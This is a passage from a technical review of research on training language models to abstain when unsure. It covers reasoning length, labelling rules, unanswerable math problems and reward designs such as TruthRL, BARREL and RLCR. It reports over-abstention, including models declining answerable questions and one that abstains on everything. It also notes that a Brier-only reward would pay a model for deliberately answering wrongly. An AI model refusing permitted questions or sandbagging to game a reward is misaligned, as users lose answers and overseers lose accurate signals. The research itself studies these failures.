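More reasoning barely improved accuracy in most models. OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort but answered about the same share of questions correctly. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 percentage points on FRAMES when effort rose from low to medium, but nothing more at high effort.

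Wrong answers, as a share of all questions, often increased. On SimpleQA they rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues looked at the questions that gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly at high effort but not at low effort. At low effort it had declined 95% of them. The share of wrong answers is a product of two factors,

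$$P(\text{wrong}) = P(\text{answers}) \times P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{answers}),$$

and the first factor drove much of the increase. The model attempted more questions without knowing more answers.

One question was when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an association for AI research. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b considered several years, noted its uncertainty and declined to answer. At high effort, it suggested 2005 and kept returning to it. It imagined an entry on his CV and a list on the association's website, neither of which it could see, then answered 2005 instead of the correct year, 1993.

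Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the human tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They also report that the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long on average, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens than at low effort.

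Two models made fewer errors with more reasoning. Higher reasoning effort reduced Grok-3 mini's rate of wrong answers by 2 to 8 points, depending on the test. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's rate on SimpleQA fell by over 12 points as its reasoning grew from about 530 to 1,580 tokens. Knowledge again had little to do with the improvement, since about nine in ten of the errors that disappeared on SimpleQA became abstentions and the rest became correct answers. More reasoning made these two models more cautious, whereas it made gpt-oss-20b less cautious.

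The method of control also seems to matter. Of the five models whose reasoning the researchers prolonged with "Wait", none showed a consistent rise in errors, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B improved. The clear increases were in OpenAI's models, which have an effort setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has a token budget. An effort setting may change more than length, because developers can train a model to behave differently at each level, including how readily it answers. The experiment therefore shows the effect of asking for more effort, but gives less direct evidence about length itself.

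The researchers also used the extra computation for separate attempts, sampling up to 15 responses to each question and taking the most common one as the final answer. Accuracy barely changed for most of the five models, but wrong answers became less frequent for all five, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini. When the vote removed an error, it usually replaced it with an abstention. A plausible reason is that a model's wrong guesses vary between attempts, while its abstentions are all the same response.

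### When too little reasoning hurts

Very short limits also caused errors. Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro budgets from 256 to 2,048 tokens. On SimpleQA, both models gained over 6 points of accuracy between 256 and 1,024 tokens, but did not improve further at 2,048. At 256 tokens, they often ran out of tokens before finishing their reasoning.

When this happened, Flash tended to abstain, so the short limit kept down its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Pro more often answered anyway. One question asked who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, Pro worked out that she would have been born in 1958, then answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it also worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968, and correctly answered Harold Wilson. Across FRAMES, 71.5% of the errors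 that Pro avoided with the larger budget became correct answers.

Some reasoning is also much better than none for many models. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 answered 20.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 24.5% wrongly. At low effort, which used fewer than 500 tokens on average, it answered 41.4% correctly and 14.9% wrongly. With some reasoning, Qwen3-8B gained no accuracy on the same test, but its wrong answers fell from 77.1% to 30.0% because it declined about 67% of the questions instead of 19%.

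To explain why the benefit runs out, Zhao and colleagues use information theory. Let A be the correct answer to a question c, p̂ the trained model, T the text it produces while reasoning, and R̂ its final answer. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Without outside sources, everything in the reasoning comes from the model, so

$$I(A;\hat R \mid c) \;\le\; I(A;T \mid c) \;\le\; I(A;\hat p \mid c).$$

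The final answer can't carry more information about the truth than the model already held. If m answers are equally likely beforehand, a standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy:

$$P(\hat R \neq A \mid c) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{I(A;\hat p \mid c) + \log 2}{\log m}.$$

When the model has no information about a birthday, m is 365 and the error rate is at least about 88%, however long the model reasons. Random guessing would produce even more errors. The theorem counts an abstention as an error, so it explains why accuracy stops rising but can't predict whether a model will guess or abstain. It also allows for reasoning to help when the model knows the relevant facts but hasn't yet combined them, as in the question about Diana.

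A search tool removes the limit by bringing in new information. On 200 questions about hard-to-find facts, more reasoning with search raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens didn't change accuracy and raised the share of wrong answers by over 10 percentage points.

All of this evidence concerns unknown questions. For underspecified ones, a baseline training run by Tsvilodub and colleagues provides some of the most useful evidence. They rewarded four models for correct answers and proper abstentions, with no penalty for length. Abstention recall rose, but average reasoning on unanswerable questions fell only from 1,261 tokens to 1,170, so long reasoning can't have been the only thing stopping the models from abstaining.

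## How does the training data mark which questions to answer and which to decline?

Trainers identify questions the model can't answer by testing it, and they create underspecified questions by editing solvable problems. Both methods mislabel some questions. Even with correct labels, a model may learn a distinction the trainers didn't intend.

### Asking the model what it knows

BARREL counts a factual question as known if any of the model's sampled answers matches the reference answer. Yang and colleagues put each question to the model with K different prompts, each containing a few worked examples, and sampled L answers per prompt.

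They don't state K or L, although the effect of the rule depends on the total. If the model is right with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one right answer in n attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With 16 attempts, for example, a question that the model gets right only 5% of the time has a 56% chance of counting as known. With 64 attempts, the chance is 96%, so the rule becomes more lenient as the number of attempts grows.

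False matches make the rule even more lenient, because one among all the samples is enough to make an unknown question count as known. Yang and colleagues' program accepts any response that contains one of the listed answers, and its verdicts were 88% accurate on 100 responses that people had also judged.

A lenient rule marks a question as one to answer even if the model gets it right in only a few attempts. This can be useful because a model prone to repeated second-guessing may reach the right answer but often abandon it, and training on the question lets it learn to keep that answer. However, the rule also trains the model to answer questions it got right by luck.

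Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule works badly when a model alternates between two answers, and that some of their SFT labels are wrong. If the correct answer is Puccini and a model picks at random between Puccini and Prokofiev, it is right half the time but will almost certainly be right at least once in 16 attempts. They expect the reinforcement learning that follows to correct some of the resulting errors, because its reward depends on the model's answer, not on the label.

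The researchers drew 2,400 known questions for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 1,900 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from the same pool of 6,000. They added 800 unknown questions, a ratio of roughly three known to one unknown. When they raised the share of known questions in the SFT data, accuracy rose, but the sum of accuracy and false abstentions hardly changed. The model was declining fewer questions it could already answer, not gaining knowledge.

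### Stricter rules

R-Tuning (2024) marks a question for answering if the starting model got it right and for declining if the model got it wrong. If that check uses a single answer, the label depends partly on chance. A question the model gets right 5% of the time has a 5% chance of being marked for answering, and one it gets right half the time is equally likely to be marked either way.

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule and applies it to smaller units, the individual claims within a response. The data is general instruction data, in which one response may contain a dozen facts. GPT-5 mini split each response into claims and wrote five questions about each factual claim. The base model answered every question twice, and GPT-5 mini judged whether each of the ten answers supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. A claim counts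 as known if at least two of the five questions got a supporting answer and at most two got a contradicting one.

The table compares the three rules on claims that the model gets right 5%, 50% or 90% of the time. It assumes that the answers are independent and that any answer that doesn't support the claim contradicts it.

| Model is right | Known by one answer | Known by any of ten answers | Known by Becker and colleagues' rule |
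|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 5% | 40% | under 0.1% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 99.9% | 10% |
| 90% of the time | 90% | over 99.9% | 95% |

Most claims on which the model's answers are inconsistent count as unknown under the strict rule, but would count as known under BARREL's. The strict rule is more lenient in practice than the table suggests, because some wrong answers are unrelated to the claim and don't count against it. For the base version of Qwen3 4B, 79% of the factual claims in the training responses counted as known.

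GPT-5 mini then rewrote each response without the unknown claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little was left. Becker and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on the resulting dataset and asked it for biographies of 500 people. The fine-tuned model declined 252 times, compared with 4 for a model trained on the original responses. Wikipedia supported 56% of the claims it made, up from 36%. Supported claims fell by half, from 5,061 to 2,561. Unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, based on the published percentages.

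A second experiment shows that the answers in the training data affect abstention as much as the refusals do. The researchers made three versions of the data from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The versions differed only in the proportion of known claims in the answers.

| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies declined, of 500 | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|
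| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first learned to decline often. Most likely, training on answers full of unfamiliar facts taught the other two to answer whether or not they knew. Replacing half of the known claims caused nearly all of the drop in refusals. The experiment used one small model that doesn't write out its reasoning, and the answers without known claims also contained fewer claims overall.

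This is a reason to worry about BARREL's lenient rule, since every lucky guess adds to the training data an answer that the model can't reliably recall. The risk may be smaller for BARREL because it follows SFT with reinforcement learning, which Becker and colleagues didn't do.

Strict labels can also make a model decline questions it should answer. Becker and colleagues tested their models on UnknownBench, which mixes answerable questions with others that contain false premises or invented things. On the part that replaces nouns with made-up concepts, abstention recall rose from 51% to 79%, but the false abstention rate, calculated from the published precision and recall, rose from 24% to 47%. The false abstention rate also roughly doubled on the other two parts. Some of those abstentions may have been right, because the benchmark's labels don't account for what the tested model knows.

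### Removing a needed fact

Trainers who edit questions to make them unanswerable have to check the edits. Fan and colleagues could delete numbers at random from their school problems, but they had to pick 58 competition problems and remove a premise from each by hand. They also made 300 easier questions by joining the text of one problem to the question from another. In one example, the text is about how many cookies Paco ate, and the question is how many pencils someone has.

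The kind of edit strongly affects how hard the gap is to notice. DeepSeek-R1 declined 84% of the mismatched questions, but only 16.5% of the school problems with a missing number and 4% of the competition problems with a missing premise. Training on obvious mismatches alone might therefore do little to teach a model to decline questions with subtler gaps.

Shi and colleagues automated the editing to build Synthetic Unanswerable Math, a large set of unanswerable competition problems. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini solvable problems and five ways to make them unanswerable: deleting a key fact, making a key fact vague, adding an impossible condition, asking about something that isn't in the problem, or deleting the question itself. The model could also leave a problem unchanged if no edit seemed plausible.

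One pair of problems shows how much a few words can matter. In the original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number.

Erasing one number from the list 1 to n leaves an average between n/2 and (n + 2)/2. The average here is 602/17, so n must be 69 or 70. The count of remaining numbers must be a multiple of 17 for their sum to be whole, so n = 69 and 68 numbers remain. The full list adds up to 2,415 and the remaining numbers add up to 68 × 602/17 = 2,408, so the erased number is 7.

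The edited version leaves out the fact that the list starts with 1. Working through the other possible lists of positive numbers gives exactly four solutions:

| Numbers on the board | Number erased |
|---|---|
| 1 to 69 | 7 |
| 10 to 61 | 40 |
| 18 to 52 | 21 |
| 27 to 44 | 37 |

A model trained only on solvable problems assumed that there were 18 numbers on the board and answered 37. A model whose training included unanswerable problems correctly replied "I don't know", but justified this by claiming that infinitely many combinations would fit, when only four do. The reward depended on what was in the final answer box, so it couldn't discourage this kind of mistake in the reasoning.

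Checking these edits takes a lot of work because a reader may need to solve an olympiad problem to tell whether it still has an answer. Two of the researchers reviewed 300 randomly chosen edits and judged that o3-mini had made a valid unanswerable problem 87% of the time, and GPT-4o 67%. The researchers used o3-mini for the full set, so about one in eight of its labels is probably wrong. The two reviewers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

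### Mixing unanswerable problems into training

Shi and colleagues found that models abstained less after reinforcement learning on solvable problems alone. To counter this, they replaced 10% of the training problems with these unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to them. They kept the reward for solvable problems and the instructions in the prompt the same.

The table shows how often the trained models abstained on 600 human-written, unanswerable word problems, and their average accuracy on five tests of solvable math problems. The averages give each test equal weight.

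| Model | Abstained, no mixing | Abstained, 10% mixed in | Accuracy, no mixing | Accuracy, 10% mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 53% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 53% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 34% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 49% | 47% |

With the remedy, three of the models abstained more often than they had before any reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from abstaining on 30% of these problems to 85%. Average accuracy fell by two to four points. The largest losses, of 3 to 10 points, were on a competition test with only 40 questions, so they are less certain even though the researchers averaged eight runs. On the standard school problems, the losses ranged from 0 to 5 points.

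When a tenth of the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost about as much accuracy as the other models but learned almost no abstention. Raising that share to 30% brought its average abstention rate across the unanswerable test sets to about 90%. The model may have abstained so rarely at first that the smaller share produced too few successful abstentions for training to reinforce.

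Shi and colleagues also tried making 1% and 50% of the training problems unanswerable. With 1%, abstention hardly improved in any of the models. With 50%, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on about 95% of unanswerable questions, but its average accuracy on solvable ones fell from about 55% to 45%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 36% to 25%. The unanswerable problems replaced solvable ones, so at 50% the models had half as many solvable problems to learn from. The reported accuracy doesn't separate wrong answers from false abstentions, so it isn't clear how much of the loss came from abstaining on solvable problems.

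### Learning the wrong distinction

The models trained on unanswerable mathematics also declined far more unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live. Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate on 1,032 such questions rose from 1% to 94%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rose from 9% to 99%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about their uncertainty and recognise the limits of their knowledge.

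After training on math problems edited by o3-mini, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems and still solved 85% of a standard set of school problems, so it could tell the two sets apart. The test problems came from people, so it can't have relied entirely on quirks of o3-mini's wording.

The factual result is much weaker because every factual question in the test was unanswerable. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything outside mathematics would have scored 100%. Ruling this out would have required testing the models on factual questions they could answer.

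*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that a good abstention score can be misleading. The paper studies embodied question answering, in which a robot or simulated agent answers questions about a place from what its camera has recorded. The test set combines 1,636 answerable questions from an earlier benchmark with 1,636 that annotators wrote to be unanswerable. Whether a question is answerable often depends on the scene. For example, an agent asked what is on the white cabinet should answer if there is one white cabinet and abstain if there are several.

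The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images as well as text, to abstain on the unanswerable questions. Abstention recall rose from 27% to 83%, and the model sorted 87% of all questions correctly. They repeated the experiment with randomised images and again with no images. They also trained two simple text classifiers on the questions alone, one using weighted word counts and the other using BERT, a small language model from 2018.

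| System | Abstention recall | Questions sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 27% | 60% |
| Fine-tuned, with images | 83% | 87% |
| Fine-tuned, images randomised | 83% | 86% |
| Fine-tuned, text only | 86% | 87% |
| Word-count classifier | 85% | 86% |
| BERT classifier | 86% | 85% |

The model that could see the scene did no better than a program that counted words. Words such as "who" and "design" were much more common in one kind of question (those to answer or those to decline) than in the other, and the model had learned to rely on them. When Wu and colleagues gave it the same question about different scenes, it gave identical responses even when it should have answered for one scene and abstained for another.

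The data is partly at fault. Different writers produced the answerable and unanswerable questions, so the wording could differ for reasons unrelated to the scene. This is much less likely with a pair like the blackboard problem, because the two versions share almost all their words. Anyone preparing such data can also use the word-count classifier as an easy check. If it can separate the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones, a high abstention score is weak evidence that a model has understood them.

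Unknown questions raise a different difficulty, because the model may have no way of applying even accurate labels to new questions. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) divides the factual errors of Llama 3 8B into two kinds. In the first, the model has no knowledge to support its answer. For example, it might say that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland when it has no information about her. In the second, a real association leads to the wrong answer. The model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together in its training text.

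To sort the errors, the researchers stopped information about the person or thing in question from reaching the rest of the sentence inside the model, then measured how much the model's predictions changed. An error counted as associated if the predictions changed more than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Of 8,787 errors, 16% were associated.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to decline 1,000 unassociated errors while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. They tested it on 200 new questions of each kind:

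| Before training, the model had given | Declined after training |
|---|---|
| An unassociated error | 82% |
| An associated error | 28% |
| A correct answer | 29.5% |

The model declined associated errors no more often than correct answers, so on this test it had not learned to tell the two apart. It had instead learned to recognise when it lacked knowledge about the subject. Training on 1,000 associated errors didn't solve the problem, as the model then declined only 33% of new associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones.

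Cheang and colleagues found a likely reason in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question. They trained classifiers on these activations to tell errors from correct answers. Given one error and one correct answer, the best classifier picked out the error 93% of the time when it was unassociated, but only 69% of the time when it was associated. Guessing would give 50%. The activations when the model recalls a false association are much like those when it recalls a fact. Some of this similarity follows from how the researchers defined associated errors, but they also found it in parts of the computation that their definition did not use.

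A stricter sampling rule would not remove this obstacle. If a model answers Chicago every time, all the rules described above correctly count Obama's birthplace as unknown. Training on this label can teach the model to decline this question but does little to help it recognize its next confident mistake. Such mistakes are also more common on familiar subjects. For the most popular group of subjects, measured by Wikipedia page visits, associated errors made up about 30% of all errors. Cheang and colleagues had models complete short sentences without a chain of thought. A reasoning model could in principle catch the error by recalling other facts about Obama, but they did not test any reasoning models.

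## Which rewards make a model abstain only when it is unsure?

A ternary reward, which gives different values to correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, can teach a model to decline questions it can't answer without anyone labelling them first. Answering earns more on average than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above a threshold set by the three values. Training doesn't always produce a model that answers only above this threshold, and in some experiments it produced one that declined every question.

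### How three rewards set a threshold

Write r_c, r_a and r_w for the rewards for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer, and p for the chance that the model's answer is correct. Answering earns p·r_c + (1 − p)·r_w on average. This is more than the reward for abstaining if

$$p > \frac{r_a - r_w}{r_c - r_w}.$$

The threshold depends only on the relative sizes of the gaps between the rewards. Adding the same amount to all three rewards, or multiplying all three by the same positive number, does not change it.

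*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) introduces Reinforced Hesitation, which replaces the −1 with −λ, a penalty that the trainer chooses. BARREL penalizes abstaining as well as wrong answers.

| Method | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
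| TruthRL | +1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| BARREL | +1 | −0.5 | −1 | 25% |
| Reinforced Hesitation | +1 | 0 | −λ | λ/(1 + λ) |

In Reinforced Hesitation, a penalty of λ for a wrong answer sets the confidence threshold for answering at λ/(1 + λ), so penalties of 1, 5 and 20 give thresholds of 50%, 83% and 95%. Kalai and colleagues proposed deducting t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer on a test, where t is the threshold, which is the same formula solved for λ.

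The threshold is the lowest chance of success at which the model should answer, so its average accuracy on the questions it answers can be much higher than the threshold. Under BARREL's rewards, a model that is 30% sure should answer, although it will usually be wrong. On an underspecified question, the chance of success is effectively zero, so any threshold above zero favours abstaining.

### How a group of responses replaces the label

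GRPO compares each response with the others in its group, without calculating p. This comparison takes the place of a label. The table shows the advantages in two groups of eight responses under BARREL's rewards.

| Group | Mean reward | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, 3 abstained, 4 wrong | −0.56 | +2.46 | +0.10 | −0.69 |
| 4 correct, 1 abstained, 3 wrong | +0.06 | +0.99 | −0.59 | −1.12 |

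Abstaining earns −0.5 in both groups. This is slightly above the mean in the first group, so training makes abstaining a little more likely there, but it is well below the mean in the second, where training makes it less likely.

The abstention reward r_a is above a group's mean reward exactly when the share of attempted answers that are correct is below the threshold. Every abstention earns r_a, so the group's mean is below r_a only if the mean reward of the attempts is too. In the first group, 1 of 5 attempts is correct (20%), which is below BARREL's threshold of 25%, so r_a is above the group's mean. In the second, 4 of 7 are correct (57%), so r_a is below it.

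BARREL's rewards can favour the wrong behaviour in a single group. If a model is right 40% of the time and a group contains five attempts, there is a 34% chance that at most one is correct, in which case the rewards favour abstaining on a question the model should answer. These mistakes partly cancel out over many groups. The correct answer in the first group also has by far the largest advantage, so if the model can learn to give it more often, later groups will favour answering.

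Wei and colleagues found that during training, abstaining became more common in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, and less common in groups with at least one correct answer. They describe the second kind of group as discouraging abstention, which is slightly too broad, because under their rewards abstaining has a negative advantage only if correct answers outnumber wrong ones.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether it helps to label the questions the model can't answer. They sampled 256 responses to each training question, marked the question as unknown if none was correct, and gave +1 for abstaining on unknown questions. With the ternary reward, the labels made the results slightly worse. They suggest this is because the labels describe the model before training, while what it can answer changes during training.

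### What happened when researchers moved the threshold

Wei and colleagues trained two non-reasoning models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with and without documents from a search, on questions from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. The table gives Llama's results on CRAG. The binary reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
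|---|---|---|---|
| With documents, before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| With documents, binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| With documents, ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| No documents, before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| No documents, binary reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| No documents, ternary reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

Compared with the binary reward, the ternary reward lowered accuracy by about four points and cut wrong answers by at least half, both with and without documents. With documents, the model answered more questions correctly than it had before training. Without documents, it answered slightly fewer correctly, so nearly all of the improvement came from replacing wrong answers with abstentions.

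Training with the ternary reward did not make the model abstain often on school mathematics problems, where abstaining would mostly have been a mistake. On GSM8K, a standard test of such problems, the model abstained 2.7% of the time and solved 84.6%. A model trained to abstain using R-Tuning's written examples abstained on 91.3% of the same problems.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the other two at +1 and −1. The first setting below has the same three rewards as BARREL.

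| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold made the model more cautious, as the formula predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is the best reward for abstaining, but they score models by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, which also counts an abstention as zero. If each abstention counted for half a point, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 would score 51.6 and the model trained with zero would score 49.2, so the best reward depends on how much the user values an abstention.

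Mohamadi and colleagues moved the threshold much further. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on 80,000 logic puzzles in which the solver must work out from people's statements who always tells the truth and who always lies. Only λ differed between runs, apart from small changes for the run with no penalty.

With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it solved 77.5% and abstained on 19.5%, and the remaining 3% or so were wrong or broke the required format. It abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. The threshold for answering was only 50%, but about 95% of the answers it gave were correct, presumably because few puzzles fell close to the threshold.

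With a penalty of 10, abstention rose to about 90% around step 80 of training and then settled at about 40%. By then the model was answering most of the easier puzzles again, and over 99% of its answers were correct. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything and did not recover.

The best training penalty again depended on how heavily errors were penalized in scoring. Mohamadi and colleagues scored the models at penalties other than the ones they had trained with. The model trained without a penalty scored 0.84 when errors weren't penalized and −2.36 when each error lost 20 points. The model trained with a penalty of 10 still scored 0.56 at the 20-point penalty. Models generally did best at scoring penalties close to their training penalties, although the match wasn't perfect.

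After abstaining on a puzzle, these models sometimes solved it on a new attempt. Mohamadi and colleagues gave the penalty-1 model the same puzzle up to 64 times, stopping at the first answer. This raised the share of correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5%, while wrong answers stayed below 8%. The model without a penalty solved about 85%. Retrying is much less likely to help with a question about an obscure fact.

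### Rewarding the model for naming what is missing

*Abstain-R1* adds a reward for saying what information is missing. For the prednisone question, the model would have to say that it needs the dog's weight, which a bare "I don't know" doesn't do. After SFT, *Abstain-R1* trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a mix of solvable problems and the edited competition problems from Synthetic Unanswerable Math. About 30% of the training problems were unanswerable.

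Unlike the methods above, this one needs to know which problems are answerable, because the reward differs:

| Problem | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable | – | 0 | 0.3, plus 0.7 for a correct explanation |

In one problem, x is a positive number for which cos(arctan x) = x, and the task is to find x² + y, but y is never defined. A response that abstains and points out that y is undefined earns the full 1 point. One that abstains but instead asks whether x has only one possible value earns 0.3. A small language model decides whether each explanation is correct by comparing it with a reference. Every response in the right format also earns one point.

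This reward gives the model a different decision to make. Let u be the chance that the problem is unanswerable, and p the chance of solving it if it is answerable. If the model would explain the gap correctly, abstaining earns u − (1 − u) on average and answering earns (1 − u)p, so abstaining pays if

$$u > \frac{1+p}{2+p}.$$

The result lies between 50% and 67%. If the explanation is sure to be wrong, u must exceed a threshold between 77% and 87%, so a model that can't say what is missing has less reason to abstain. On a problem that is clearly answerable but too hard, abstaining earns −1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so the model should guess. The reward therefore teaches the model to abstain on underspecified questions but discourages it from abstaining on answerable questions it can't solve.

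The paper's own test combines new edited problems with questions from the same parts of AbstentionBench as the SFT examples. On this test, abstention recall rose from 9.4% to 68.1%. The model abstained and correctly explained why on 55.1% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 46.5% for DeepSeek-R1, which is over 200 times as large. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, and false abstention rose from 18.8% to 20.4%. On two sets the model had not trained on, recall rose by 9 or 10 points. A later section covers independent tests.

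Retraining without individual components showed what each contributed:

| Version | Accuracy | False abstention | Abstention recall | Abstained with correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No reward for explanations | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| No penalty for false abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| No SFT | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
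| No unanswerable problems | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

The reward for explanations made a fairly small difference. The model learned to explain mostly from SFT, probably because a model that never names the missing information can't earn the extra 0.7. The penalty for false abstention mattered much more. Without it, the model declined to answer over a third of the answerable questions. Training on unanswerable problems lowered accuracy, since the model that saw none of them (last row) was ten points more accurate.

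### Rewarding honest confidence

The model can also answer every question and state how confident it is, leaving the user to decide which answers to trust. Damani and colleagues take this approach in Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, use as a comparison for their own method. Let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let c be the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. RLCR's reward is

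$$y - (c-y)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists first used to grade forecasts. If the answer is correct with probability p, the average deduction is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2.$$

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the stated confidence c is 2(p − c). It is positive when c is below p and negative when c is above p, so the expected reward is highest when the model states its actual chance of being right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

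The Brier score alone would be a poor reward, because a model could score perfectly by deliberately answering wrongly and stating zero confidence. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the incentive to be less accurate extends to any question that an honest model gets right less than half the time. If the model states its true probability p of being correct, its average deduction is p(1 − p), which it can reduce on such questions by becoming less accurate. RLCR adds a point for a correct answer, so an honest model earns p² on average. This reward always rises with accuracy, but very slowly when p is close to zero, so Che and colleagues recommend weighting correctness more heavily than the Brier score.

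RLCR's reward is closely related to the ternary one. Suppose that the user picks a threshold t and sees the answer only if c is at least t. Multiplying the rewards of 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t) by 1 − t gives 1 − t, 0 and −t, so an answer that the user sees earns y − t. He and colleagues prove that adding this up over all possible thresholds and doubling it gives RLCR's reward:

$$2\int_0^c (y-t)\,dt = 2cy - c^2 = y-(c-y)^2.$$

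(The last step uses y² = y, which holds when y is 0 or 1.) RLCR in effect trains the model for every threshold at once, rather than for a single threshold as TruthRL does.

*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a Brier term with abstention. It measures confidence as the average probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote, rather than asking the model how confident it is. The reward is +1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, minus half the squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer therefore gets about −1.4 at 90% confidence and about −1.05 at 30%.

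Their reward for abstaining depends on how the group's attempts turned out. They assume at first that every success rate is equally likely, then use the attempts to calculate the probability Q that the model's true success rate on the question is below 50%. Each abstention earns 0.5(2Q − 1). In the earlier group with 1 correct and 4 wrong answers, Q is 89% and abstaining earns +0.39. In the group with 4 correct and 3 wrong, Q is 36% and abstaining earns −0.14.

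Zhang and colleagues compared this with TruthRL's reward on three sets of factual questions, giving the models the same Wikipedia passages each time. The averages below are calculated from their published scores.

| Model and reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TruthRL | 42% | 20% | 37% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CalibraRL | 36% | 14% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, TruthRL | 38% | 23% | 39% |
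| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, CalibraRL | 40% | 19% | 41% |

This is a clear improvement for Qwen. For Llama, CalibraRL removed as many correct answers as wrong ones, so the model mostly became more cautious. The two additions, the Brier term and the adjustable reward for abstaining, each raised average accuracy among answered questions by less than two points. Calibration error, the average gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy after grouping answers by confidence, fell by 31%.

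Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they followed the usual practice of starting with SFT. Fine-tuning the models on R-Tuning's examples before GRPO lowered final accuracy among answered questions by 9 points for Llama and 4 points for Qwen. Llama already abstained on about 36% of one question set when the prompt allowed it, so GRPO had plenty of abstentions to reinforce without SFT.

### One model for several thresholds

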